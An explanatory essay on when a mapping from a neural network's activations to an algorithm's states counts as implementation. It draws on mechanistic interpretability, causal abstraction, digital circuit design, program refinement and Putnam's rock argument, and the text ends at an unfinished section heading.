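# When a mapping from a neural network to an algorithm counts as implementation

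## What it means to say that a network runs an algorithm

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through successive layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that control this arithmetic, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. The trained network comes with no record of its method. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct such methods from a network's internals, and they often report that a trained network "implements" some algorithm, such as a known way of adding two numbers.

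The claim that a network runs an algorithm rests on a mapping, a rule that assigns states of the network to states of the algorithm. Under such a rule, certain values in certain units might mean that the network has just carried a one while adding. People disagree about which mappings describe a fact about the network and which are only interpretations imposed on it. Philosophers had much the same argument about brains and rocks decades before language models existed.

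### One function, two algorithms

In *Functionalism at Forty*, the philosopher Paul Churchland gives the textbook definition of a function as a set of input-output pairs, with one output for each possible input. An algorithm is a procedure with definite intermediate steps, and two different procedures can produce the same pairs.

John Morrison (2024) gives a very small example in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*. Suppose a network learns to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add two, 2x + 2, or it might add one and then double the sum, 2(x + 1).

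| Input x | Middle step of 2x + 2 | Middle step of 2(x + 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The two procedures are algebraically equivalent, so they agree on every other number as well. They differ only in their intermediate values, and even those match when the input is 1. So no test that looks only at inputs and outputs can tell the procedures apart, however many new inputs it tries. Some machine-learning researchers judge networks this way, and Morrison objects to it for this reason.

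Under the standard proposal in both philosophy and mechanistic interpretability, a network implements 2(x + 1) only if some intermediate part of it corresponds to x + 1, and it implements 2x + 2 only if some part corresponds to 2x. Morrison objects that for the vast majority of networks nobody has found such parts, perhaps because they don't exist. The network may also have memorized four answers and have no intermediate step of either kind.

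### What there is to map

A caption in *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, *Scientific American*, 1990) describes the basic design of a three-layer network. Input units pass a pattern of activations along weighted connections to a hidden layer. An activation is the number that a unit takes on a given input. The hidden units sum what they receive, producing a new pattern, which the output layer transforms again. The weights set the strength of each connection and stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input.

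Morrison's test network has one input unit, hidden layers of eight, four and eight units, and one output unit. This gives it eighty connections, and twenty activations between the input and the output. If the network computes x + 1 as an intermediate step, that value must be represented in those twenty activations, possibly spread across several of them.

Researchers can have full access to a neural network and still not understand how it works. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that an experimenter can record every weight and activation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds that, unlike with brains or economies, one can also manipulate these small-scale variables with perfect precision. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that researchers have a complete description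 of a trained image classifier and still cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) notes that the list of a network's matrices is a procedure if one treats each matrix operation as primitive, meaning a step that the description does not break down further. An algorithm can be found in any network this way, but it only repeats the original description of the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) places the matrix multiplications at what it calls the "implementation level", about which, formally, there is almost nothing left to learn. "Implementation" has a different meaning there than "implements" has in "the network implements an algorithm". The claims that people argue over concern a shorter or more abstract procedure, with steps such as "add one".

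A network's architecture also does not determine whether it runs an algorithm. An engineer can build a network whose modules match the subroutines of a target algorithm, and this may well help it learn. But the computation depends on the trained weights as well as the architecture. As *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the resemblance therefore does not guarantee that the trained network has any algorithmic reading.

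### Causal models, interventions and mappings

To compare a network with an algorithm, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a stated function that computes its value from other variables. The algorithm 2(x + 1) becomes a model with three variables: an input X, a middle variable M = X + 1, and an output Y = 2M. The algorithm 2x + 2 has the same shape but a different middle variable, D = 2X, and a different last step, Y = D + 2. A network is a causal model too, with one variable for each activation.

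These models are causal because one can override any of their variables. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, ignoring whatever would normally determine it, and lets the rest of the computation run. Setting M to 7 makes the output 14, whatever the input was, while setting D to 7 makes it 9. Interventions therefore seem to distinguish the two algorithms, which inputs and outputs alone could not do.

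But an experimenter who opens up a network finds no variable with the label M or D. She finds activations, and needs a mapping that, in the words of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), "translates the states of a neural network into an algorithms' states". The least that such a mapping must do is to respect the steps. Take any state s of the network. One can let the network run on to its next state and then translate, or one can translate s first and then take the algorithm's step. Both routes have to end in the same place:

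translate(next network state after s) = algorithm's step(translate(s))

A very small network shows what this does and doesn't require. Suppose the network has one hidden unit, with activation h = 5x, and its output is 0.4h + 2. For an input of 3, the hidden activation is 15 and the output is 8, as it should be.

Suppose someone claims that h divided by 5 corresponds to the algorithm's x + 1. For an input of 3, h divided by 5 is 3, but x + 1 is 4. Doubling 3 gives 6, but the network outputs 8. The claim is therefore false, which shows that the test can rule out some mappings.

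Another mapping treats 0.4h as the algorithm's 2x. For an input of 3, 0.4h is 6, the algorithm adds two, and the result is 8. This mapping works for every input, and it also holds under intervention. If we set h to 30, the network outputs 14, and the algorithm also outputs 14 when we set its middle variable to the corresponding value, 12. The network therefore implements 2x + 2.

The activation h can be mapped to the algorithm's x + 1 just as well, using h/5 + 1. For an input of 3, this gives 4, which doubles to 8. If h is forced to 30, it gives 7, which doubles to 14. Both mappings work because 2x and x + 1 carry the same information. Each can be calculated from the other, so an activation that stands for the first can also stand for the second under a different mapping. The earlier contrast between 14 and 9 no longer distinguishes the algorithms, because "set the middle variable to 7" means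 a different physical change under each mapping. Either the network runs both algorithms, or something beyond the agreement of the two routes decides between them.

According to the "simple mapping account", a system performs a computation if some mapping takes its physical states to computational states so that the physical transitions match the computational ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces this account to Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. Causal abstraction, the formal theory on which Geiger and colleagues draw, also requires interventions to match. The little network meets both requirements in two different ways.

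### Implementation and interpretation

A system implements an algorithm when it really runs it. An interpretation describes the system in the algorithm's terms, and it can be useful whether or not the system implements anything. Someone who predicts a network's outputs with the formula 2(x + 1) has a good interpretation of the network even if it memorized its four answers. Similarly, a computer program can model a river or an ecosystem step by step, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it doesn't follow that the river computes.

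The line between systems that run an algorithm and systems that don't is hard to draw, and some philosophers doubt that it exists. John Searle argued that which computation a system performs depends on how an observer interprets it. David Chalmers and other defenders of causal accounts hold that it depends on the system's causal structure, which exists independently of any observer.

Geiger and colleagues take a third position. They accept a deliberately minimal notion of implementation that requires only that the algorithm's variables and interventions match the network's under some mapping, and they are inclined to allow any mapping. Many people feel that in some of these cases the network does not really implement the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues attribute that feeling to ideas about good explanation. On their account, the claim of implementation is true but explains little. A critic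 who wants a stricter definition could agree with them about the outcome of every experiment and still disagree about whether to call it implementation.

People favor stricter conditions on mappings because of the vacuity objection. If the conditions are loose enough, every system can be mapped to every algorithm, so we learn nothing about a network from being told that it implements a particular one.

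### Doubts that networks run algorithms at all

A more radical response is to give up looking for algorithms. Morrison lists both Churchlands, and Lillicrap and Kording, among those who deny that we can understand neural networks in terms of algorithms, though for quite different reasons.

The Churchlands criticized classical artificial intelligence, which treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols under rules. Its proponents justified ignoring the brain by arguing that different machines running quite different programs can compute the same function, so how the brain computes it doesn't matter. Churchland and Churchland replied that the classical architecture had performed badly at tasks that brains do quickly, and was probably the wrong one. In his later essay, Paul Churchland proposed that the unit of computation is instead the transformation of one pattern of activations into another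 through a large matrix of connections, without sentences or syntactic rules.

This is a reason to doubt that networks run algorithms that operate on sentences, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they run algorithms at all. Computing 2(x + 1) doesn't require sentences, and a network that only transforms patterns of activations could still compute x + 1 as an intermediate result.

Lillicrap and Kording make a stronger argument, which is that a trained network may have no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Networks that classify photographs are also hard to compress. In the work they cite, researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and a human could not read what remained. They suggest that this is because a network may have absorbed a great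 many facts about the world that no short principle generates, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them.

*Mathematical Informatics* reaches a similar expectation from a theorem that most programs have no algorithm substantially more compact than themselves. It infers that a generic setting of a network's weights should not be expected to have one either.

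Both arguments leave open the possibility that some trained networks run compact algorithms. Lillicrap and Kording do not explicitly say that a trained network runs no algorithm, and they allow that people may one day understand an image classifier. The theorem is about most programs, and training does not choose weights at random. A network that has learned to add, or to judge whether two shapes are the same, faces a task much closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go. If any trained networks contain compact algorithms, the most likely candidates are those trained on small tasks like these. But finding a short algorithm for addition would not show that a whole language model has one.

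### Conditions on a valid mapping

Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm must say which mappings don't count, or the claim is empty. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed at least six conditions for ruling mappings out.

- The mapping holds for runs that did not happen, so that with a different input or state the system would still have followed the algorithm.
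- It matches part to part, with a separate component of the system for each component of the algorithm.
- It is simple or cheap to compute.
- It picks out what the network itself uses, and not information that merely happens to be present.
- It predicts new cases, beyond those used to find it.
- It is unique, in that no rival algorithm or mapping fits equally well.

The first two conditions are philosophers' answers to Putnam and Searle. Chalmers proposed the second in addition to a causal requirement. In the philosophical version of the simplicity condition, the best mapping is the one that the shortest program can express. In interpretability, simplicity usually means that the mapping must be linear, such as a rotation of a layer's activations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the fourth condition as a criterion for representation, which activations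 do not meet merely by correlating with some property. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) concerns uniqueness. The question in its subtitle is whether mechanistic interpretability is "identifiable", meaning whether the evidence can single out one explanation.

The conditions can conflict. People often defend linear mappings by arguing that later parts of a system can easily read out information in linear form, which makes simplicity a rough guide to what the network uses. But Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly. A strict linearity rule would reject the mapping that captures what these networks use.

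They put most weight on prediction, at least when the aim is explanation. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, and a mapping that does not reflect how the network works is unlikely to hold for the rest. Some evidence suggests that better mappings do hold. In work they cite, researchers located an algorithm's variables inside a model using only linear mappings, which helped predict how the model would behave on variants of the task, such as when a question about prices switches from one currency to another.

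The network with h = 5x is a hard case for nearly all of these criteria. Both of its mappings hold for every input and every intervention. Both match one hidden unit to one middle variable, and the output depends on that unit. Both also predict the output correctly for any number. The mapping to 2x + 2 is slightly simpler, since it needs only one multiplication while the other also needs an addition, but it would be odd for so small a difference to determine what the network is doing. The uniqueness requirement is the only one that rules out either mapping, and it rules out both. Morrison avoids the problem by measuring how quickly the network learns other functions instead of looking for the middle step.

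## A program running on a digital chip

The small network with h = 5x could count as running either of two procedures, and we could not distinguish between them by observing its outputs or intervening on it. A pocket calculator doesn't raise this problem. Even someone who thinks, as Searle does, that a computation depends on an observer's interpretation will agree about which interpretation is right for a calculator. It helps to know why the calculator case is so easy.

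### From voltages to numbers

A circuit that adds two four-bit numbers has eight input wires and five output wires, one of them for the final carry. The voltage on each wire can vary continuously, and engineers use two thresholds to turn it into a bit. In the 5-volt logic chips that were standard for decades, an input of 0.8 volts or less counts as 0, and an input of 2.0 volts or more counts as 1. A voltage in between counts as neither, so the designer has to make sure that no wire is in that range when another part of the circuit reads it.

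Manufacturers make this possible by holding outputs to a stricter standard than inputs. A gate in one of these chips outputs at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. A signal can therefore pick up 0.4 volts of noise on its way to the next gate and still count as the same bit. The next gate outputs a clean signal again, so small errors don't build up over thousands of gates. The designers built the circuit to behave the same whether a wire is at 2.5 volts or 3.1 volts.

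The adder handles one column at a time, from the right, as a child does on paper. In each column it takes one bit from each number and a carry from the column before. The sum bit is 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and the carry out is 1 if at least two of them are. For the inputs 0110 and 0011:

| Place value | First number | Second number | Carry in | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
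| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum bits, with the largest place first, are 1001. To read a string of bits as an integer, one adds the place values of the bits that are 1. So 0110 is 4 + 2 = 6, 0011 is 2 + 1 = 3, and 1001 is 8 + 1 = 9.

The carries take time to travel. If they all start at 0 and each column takes a moment to react, the output wires will show 0101, then 0001, then 1001, so someone who read them continuously would get 5, 1 and 9. For this reason the mapping applies only at the ticks of a clock, which the designer makes slow enough for the last carry to arrive. The voltages between ticks don't correspond to any state of the algorithm.

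Using the same code for the inputs and the output also matters. Suppose someone replaces the adder with eight bare wires, which carry 0110 and 0011 straight through. If the rule for reading the output is "take these two numbers and report their sum", the result is still 9, but the reader does the adding. Requiring the output to use the same code as the inputs rules out this reading.

The code for reading bits as integers is still a choice. Abadi and Lamport give an example in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988). A specification requires a register to start at the integer −3, and the actual register starts with the bits 1111100. Whether this is correct depends on the code. In one's complement, which negates a number by flipping all its bits, 1111100 is −3. In two's complement, which nearly all computers use today, it is −4. As an unsigned number, it is 124.

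A similar thing happens if we swap the roles of high and low voltage in the adder. The inputs are then 1001 and 1100, or 9 and 12, and the output is 0110, or 6. Under the swapped code, the circuit computes a + b + 1 and drops any multiple of 16, and 9 + 12 + 1 is 22, which is 16 + 6. The same formula holds for all 256 pairs of inputs. (The usual reading also drops multiples of 16, unless one counts the final carry.) So the physics of the adder alone doesn't determine whether it computes a + b or a + b + 1. The manufacturer decides this by specifying that high means 1, and whoever wires up the keypad and the display follows the same convention, so a person who presses 6 and 3 sees a 9.

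### When two histories leave a machine in the same state

An adder has no memory, but most machines do, so their response to an input depends on earlier ones. A machine's state is the information about its past that can still affect its future behavior. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s, makes this precise. Two input histories lead to the same state if the machine would respond the same way to any later inputs after either one.

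One example is a machine that reads bits one at a time and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The histories 1 and 1011 both contain an odd number of 1s, so the machine's reports will always agree if the same input follows each. The histories 1 and 11 require different reports immediately. Every history therefore belongs to one of two classes, odd or even. By the theorem, the smallest machine that does this task has one state for each class, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. Some tasks have infinitely many classes, so no machine with finitely many states can do them. For example, a machine that checks whether a string has as many 0s as 1s must distinguish every number of leading 0s, because each needs a different number of 1s to balance it.

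Suppose an engineer builds the parity machine from a two-bit counter that cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11. The machine reports the counter's last bit. It has four states, although two would be enough. States 01 and 11 lead to the same reports whatever inputs follow, so a mapping can send both to "odd" without losing anything that affects the machine's output.

Under the theorem, two states count as the same if they lead to the same future outputs, which is too coarse for telling algorithms apart. For example, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) always give the same output, so distinguishing them requires comparing their steps.

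### The program that never got written

Around 1970, the British computer scientist Robin Milner worked out a way to compare programs step by step. He first described it in a handwritten memo, which the blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces. Milner had noticed that programmers often store data in an unnatural form for speed but still think about it in its natural form. His example was a program that replaces every occurrence of a character with a given piece of text, so that "foo", with "bar" in place of each "o", becomes "fbarbar". This is simple to describe using strings, but the program he had in mind worked on arrays of characters. He proposed that the real program simulates "the ideal program that never got written".

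To show this, one lists pairs of a real state and the ideal state it stands for, then checks that whenever both states in a pair take a step, the two new states also form a pair. Davide Sangiorgi, a former student of Milner's whom the post quotes, thinks the method is strong because its checks are local. One examines a single pair at a time and never has to follow a whole run, so a short proof can cover infinitely many runs. Programs that simulate each other form classes, and Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, described these classes only as "approximations" to the algorithms the programs express.

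Tony Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972) uses a function in place of the pairs. Hoare's abstraction function takes each state of the actual data to the abstract object that it represents. One of his examples is a set of integers that a program stores in an array, with a counter for how many places are in use. The array 5, 2, 9 represents the set {2, 5, 9}, and so does the array 9, 5, 2. For every operation, such as removing a number, two routes have to agree:

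abstraction(array after the program's operation) = set operation(abstraction(array))

The mappings for the network with one hidden unit had to meet the same requirement.

Suppose the program removes a number by deleting the first copy it finds. This works on the array 5, 2, 9 but not on 5, 2, 5, which represents {2, 5}. Removing 5 leaves 2, 5, which still represents {2, 5} instead of {2}. The proof therefore needs an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the program can reach. Here the invariant is that no number occurs twice, and the insertion routine must maintain it by checking whether a number is already in the array before adding it. As with the forbidden voltage band, the mapping covers only some of the physically possible states, which is legitimate because part of the system keeps it in those states.

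### Slower clocks and invented memories

Real machines rarely match an algorithm step for step. A chip may take hundreds of small steps to do what its user regards as one. Abadi and Lamport's theory of refinement mappings deals with this, but its idea of implementation differs from the one this report considers for neural networks.

Jim Saxe, who introduced Abadi and Lamport's report, explained that idea with an example. A client orders circuit S, and the manufacturer delivers an epoxy brick with the right wires sticking out but a different circuit, I, inside. If everything the brick ever does at its wires is something S could have done, the client can't detect the substitution without breaking the brick open. In that case circuit I implements S, because Abadi and Lamport's definition considers only externally visible behavior.

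A refinement mapping is a way of proving that the brick is acceptable. It is a function from the states of the lower-level machine to the states of the higher-level one, and it must meet four conditions:

- It leaves the externally visible part of the state as it is.
- It takes starting states to starting states.
- It takes each lower-level step either to a permitted higher-level step or to no change at all.
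- It takes complete runs to runs that satisfy any further requirements at the higher level, for example that every request eventually gets an answer.

All but the last can be checked, as in Milner's method, by looking at single states and single steps.

The "no change at all" in the third condition accommodates machines that work at different speeds. Suppose two clocks show hours and minutes but hide the seconds. One advances one second at a time and the other ten. Rounding the one-second clock's time down to the nearest ten seconds shows that it implements the ten-second clock. Nine of every ten steps then change nothing at the higher level, which Abadi and Lamport call stuttering. No mapping exists in the other direction. The ten-second clock reaches a new minute every six steps, while the one-second clock needs fifty-nine hidden steps before each visible one, and no function of the state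 can supply the missing steps. Yet the two clocks look the same from outside, so by the definition each implements the other.

Abadi and Lamport get around such gaps by adding auxiliary variables to the description of the lower-level machine. For the clocks, an extra variable slows the faster one down. In another of their examples, the specification has a hidden three-bit clock, but the machine needs to display only the lowest bit. A device that alternates between 0 and 1 satisfies this specification, but the clock's three bits can't be worked out from the device's one. Abadi and Lamport therefore add a history variable, which records the past, in this case by counting the alternations. In his note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Lamport credits Saxe with a simple example in which history variables were not enough. Lamport then invented prophecy variables, which hold choices that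 the machine has yet to make. The paper's main theorem is that, under three technical conditions, adding history and prophecy variables can always supply a refinement mapping if the lower-level machine implements the higher-level one.

Engineers can freely use auxiliary variables to prove a system correct because, as *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) explains, adding them doesn't change the set of behaviors that the system's description allows. But auxiliary variables can't serve as evidence about what goes on inside a network. The three-bit counter for the alternating device exists only in the proof, not in the device. One could likewise give a network a history variable that records its input x. A mapping could then compute x + 1 from that record for any network that gives the right answers, including one that has memorized all four. A claim about a network's intermediate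 steps must therefore rely on states that the network really has. Stuttering is less worrying because it only lets a network spend several layers on one step of the algorithm.

### What counts as one step

All of these comparisons require a definition of a step. Gurevich's *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* uses three postulates to try to characterize step-by-step algorithms without tying them to any particular machine or programming language.

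Gurevich's sequential time postulate is that an algorithm has a set of states, some of which are initial, and a function that takes each state to the next. A state here means the complete state. For a Turing machine, the simple tape-reading machine that Alan Turing used to define computability, this includes everything on the tape and the position of the reading head.

Under the abstract state postulate, each state is a mathematical structure, meaning a collection of objects with named functions and relations on them. The names and the collection stay the same throughout a run. Replacing the objects with others that stand in the same relations makes no difference. So an algorithm that treats numbers as its basic objects can't depend on whether someone writes them in binary or decimal. If the notation does matter, then in Gurevich's view the description is at the wrong level of abstraction,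 and the state should include the notation.

The bounded exploration postulate limits the work in each step by requiring that the values of a fixed, finite list of expressions determine what changes. Gurevich's example of a violation is a procedure that checks in one step whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, has any isolated points. The procedure changes only one yes-or-no value, but it has to look at the whole graph, however large.

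Gurevich proves from the postulates that an abstract state machine, an idealized program, can imitate any algorithm that satisfies them step for step. But the postulates don't determine which operations are primitive. Gurevich allows an algorithm to multiply two matrices in a single step and leave the details to whoever implements it. He writes that deciding what a system's states are "involves choosing one of those abstraction levels".

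If the level is a matter of choice, one might hope at least for a rule that tells us when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that there isn't one. Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. Euclid's own version was closer to repeated subtraction. A third version measures the distance to the nearest multiple, above or below. For 18 and 48 they go as follows:

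| Version | Pairs of numbers along the way | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder | (18, 48), (12, 18), (6, 12) | 6 |
| Subtraction | (18, 48), (18, 30), (18, 12), (6, 12), (6, 6) | 6 |
| Nearest multiple | (18, 48), (6, 18) | 6 |

Mathematicians call the subtraction, remainder and nearest-multiple versions the Euclidean algorithm. Yet a child who can subtract but not divide can carry out only the subtraction version, and on some inputs the remainder and nearest-multiple versions share no intermediate state. Describing the versions at a lower level doesn't settle whether they are the same algorithm either. On a Turing machine that writes the number five as five strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the subtraction and remainder versions become the same program.

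Blass and colleagues think that whether two procedures count as the same algorithm depends on what one wants the algorithm for. A programmer with little memory may have to distinguish procedures that a mathematician would treat as one, because the mathematician only needs the underlying idea for a proof. They also show how small changes can add up, using quicksort, which sorts a list by choosing one item as a pivot and separating the smaller items from the larger ones. Some versions use the median of three items as the pivot, and using the median of five or seven instead would hardly make it a new algorithm. But if the sample grows to include the whole list, finding the first pivot is practically as hard as sorting, and few people would still call the result quicksort. These judgments can't all be about sameness, because if each version were the same algorithm as the next, the first and last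 would be the same too.

*Mathematical Informatics* takes this as a reason to stop asking whether two algorithms are the same and to ask whether one implements the other, a relation that can hold in one direction only. Any program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the remainder version, since repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder. The converse is false, because a program may find remainders another way. This approach seems better for networks too. Someone who claims that a network runs Euclid's algorithm can say which operations she treats as primitive, and others can then check the claim at that level without first agreeing on what makes two algorithms the same.

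### Expensive steps and crooked codes

Reisig points out in *The Expressive Power of Abstract-State Machines* that Gurevich lets any mathematical structure serve as a state, which takes his machines well beyond what is ordinarily computable. If primitive operations can be chosen freely, a description can therefore hide any amount of work inside a single step.

In 1974, Juris Hartmanis and Janos Simon studied random access machines, idealized computers whose registers can hold whole numbers of any size. Their machines could multiply two numbers or apply a logical operation to all the bits of a number, and each of these operations counted as one unit of time. Hartmanis and Simon proved that such machines can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those an ordinary machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. (An amount is polynomial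 if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.) Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems take far longer than polynomial time on any realistic computer.

The extra power comes from the size of the numbers. If a machine starts with 2 and squares it n times, it gets 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has 2ⁿ + 1 binary digits. After thirty squarings, the number has more than a billion digits, and the machine can operate on all of them in a single step. A real chip would have to handle them a few at a time. So two people can agree on every instruction in a program and still reach very different conclusions about how hard the problem is, if one counts a multiplication as a single step and the other counts operations on bits.

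Codes can hide work in much the same way. Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding for every program whether it eventually stops. But suppose we number all the programs in the ordinary way, then rename them so that the programs that stop get even numerals and the programs that run forever get odd ones. A machine can now "solve" the halting problem by checking the last binary digit of a program's numeral. Philosophers call this a deviant encoding. All the difficulty is now in the renaming, which no machine could carry out.

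In 1982, Stewart Shapiro raised the problem of which notations for numbers are acceptable. His test was the ability to count, meaning that a machine should be able to get from the numeral for any number to the numeral for the next. The deviant notation fails this test. If a machine could count in it, the machine could count from the numeral for program 0 to the numeral for program n and look at the last digit. That would solve the halting problem in the ordinary notation, which Turing showed to be impossible.

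Michael Rescorla later argued that restrictions of this kind make the standard analysis of computability circular, because one has to say which notations are computable before one can say which functions are. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot have defended Turing's analysis against the charge. The circularity matters much less to someone examining a chip than it does to the foundations of mathematics, because she isn't trying to define computation from scratch. She can ask how much work it takes to encode the inputs and decode the outputs. All of that work was in the decoding for the bare wires and is in the encoding for the deviant notation.

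### What fixes the chip's mapping

The adder does well in this respect. Reading its output means comparing four voltages with a threshold and adding up the place values. The circuit does all the carrying. The code is also the same for all 256 pairs of inputs, so nobody can choose a convenient reading for each pair. The gates maintain the mapping by pushing every signal back out of the forbidden band, which gives us a reason to expect the adder to work on inputs that nobody has tried.

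The designer also fixed the thresholds and the code before anyone used the chip, whereas philosophers drew up their mappings for rocks after the event. It is less clear that this is part of what makes the chip an adder. An archaeologist who dug up the chip in a thousand years, without a manual, would have to work out the code from the circuit. But the circuit would be the same, and it would be strange to say that it stopped adding when the last copy of the manual was lost. Knowing the code in advance mainly keeps people from deceiving themselves by adjusting the code to make the answers come out right. It also lets them choose between equally good codes. Without the display, the archaeologist might never find out whether high meant 1 or 0.

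A neural network running on a chip meets the same standard for its own arithmetic. A format published long before anyone trained the network determines which 32 bits stand for which number. The programmer writes code that multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, and software translates the code into instructions for the chip. The chip rounds its results, so the exact result of a long sum depends on the order in which the chip adds the terms. In the usual 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so adding 1 twice has no effect, while adding 2 gives 16,777,218. Allowing for this rounding, the network plainly implements its own matrix products and its nonlinearities, the simple functions it applies between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

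The dispute is about the next level up, where the trained network itself is said to implement an algorithm. Suppose the network has learned to add. No one decided before training which activations would hold the carry or at what value they would switch from 0 to 1, and no one built in a forbidden band between the two values. A researcher who thinks she has found the carry has to propose a code after training, by studying the network. She can require that the code take little computation and be the same for every input, though some researchers now use mappings so complex that they are neural networks themselves. She can also check whether the later layers use the activation as a carry, much as the display treats a high voltage as a 1.

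## Putnam's rock and the vacuity objection

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that we can interpret almost any system as running any finite automaton if we are free to choose the code after watching the system. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that takes each state to the next. Putnam was attacking functionalism, the view that a system has a mind because of how its states are organized, not what it is made of. If a rock has every such organization, organization can't be what distinguishes a mind from a rock.

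### How to find a machine in a rock

Take a two-state machine that goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock that sits on a table from noon until 12:04. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. This is plausible because its atoms are always moving, and outside light and gravity keep disturbing them.

1. Divide the four minutes into four equal intervals. Collect every exact physical state that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection r1. Do the same for the other minutes to get r2, r3 and r4. Since the rock never repeats itself, the collections don't overlap.
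2. Define two broader states. The rock is in the first whenever it is in r1 or r3, and in the second whenever it is in r2 or r4.
3. Map the first broader state to A and the second to B.

| Time | Physical state | Broader state | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | r1 | r1 or r3 | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | r2 | r2 or r4 | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | r3 | r1 or r3 | A |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | r4 | r2 or r4 | B |

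Under this mapping, the rock "runs" the machine. The mapping even passes the test of translating before or after a step, since both orders give the same result throughout the first three minutes. For a machine that cycles through A, B and C, one would group r1 with r4 instead. A longer run only requires dividing the time into more intervals.

John Searle gave a less formal version of the argument, in which the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar under some interpretation. A wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, so he thought some pattern among them was bound to match the program's structure. In an earlier version, which Shagrir traces to Ian Hinckfuss in the 1970s, a bucket of water in the sun could have the functional organization of a person if one grouped its states suitably.

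It is hard to turn many people's first reaction, that "r1 or r3" is not a real state, into an objection. Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that physicists and engineers group very different conditions under one heading all the time. For example, a given amount of heat in a rock can correspond to countless arrangements of its atoms. The two-bit counter in the previous section also had two states that both counted as "odd", but its later reports gave us a reason to group them, whereas we group r1 with r3 only because we needed an A in the first and third minutes.

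### Runs that did not happen

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts that the rock never repeats itself and doesn't object to the strange groupings, but he argues that the mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. A real implementation has to go from A to B however it got into A. If a cloud had passed over at 12:02, the rock would have gone through different physical states, and the mapping doesn't assign these to anything.

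The mapping also leaves out any state the machine didn't visit. Suppose the machine's table takes A to B, B to A, C to D and D to C. On this run the machine only alternates between A and B, so nothing in the rock corresponds to C or D. But the table also specifies what the machine would have done if it had started in C. Chalmers therefore requires every transition in the table to hold reliably, including those that never come up. A film of a calculator fails this requirement because it shows 6 + 3 = 9 whatever keys the viewer presses.

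In his rejoinder *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) claims less than Putnam did. He argues that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, meaning the sequence of states it goes through while executing a program. He thinks this is enough to challenge computational theories of consciousness, since it would be odd if what someone feels now depended on events that never took place. Even if this argument works for consciousness, it doesn't help someone who wants to understand a neural network, because she wants to know what the network would do with other inputs, and she can't learn that from a trace.

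Chalmers then found that his own requirement was easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. A wristwatch can serve as the clock, and marks on the rock can serve as the dial. For the machine with four states, we can use this mapping:

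| Clock reading | Dial at position 1 | Dial at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | C |
| 4 | B | D |

With the dial at 1, the rock goes through states A, B, A, B, even if a cloud passes overhead. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone through C, D, C, D. As long as the clock keeps running, every line of the machine's transition table holds, including for runs that didn't happen. With enough dial positions, this construction works for every finite automaton that takes no input.

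Chalmers concludes that automata without input were the wrong thing to look for. Their states form a single line that eventually enters a loop, or at most a few such lines, and a clock with a dial already has that structure. Such automata are poor descriptions of a mind or a useful program, because what either does next usually depends on its input.

### Systems that remember their inputs

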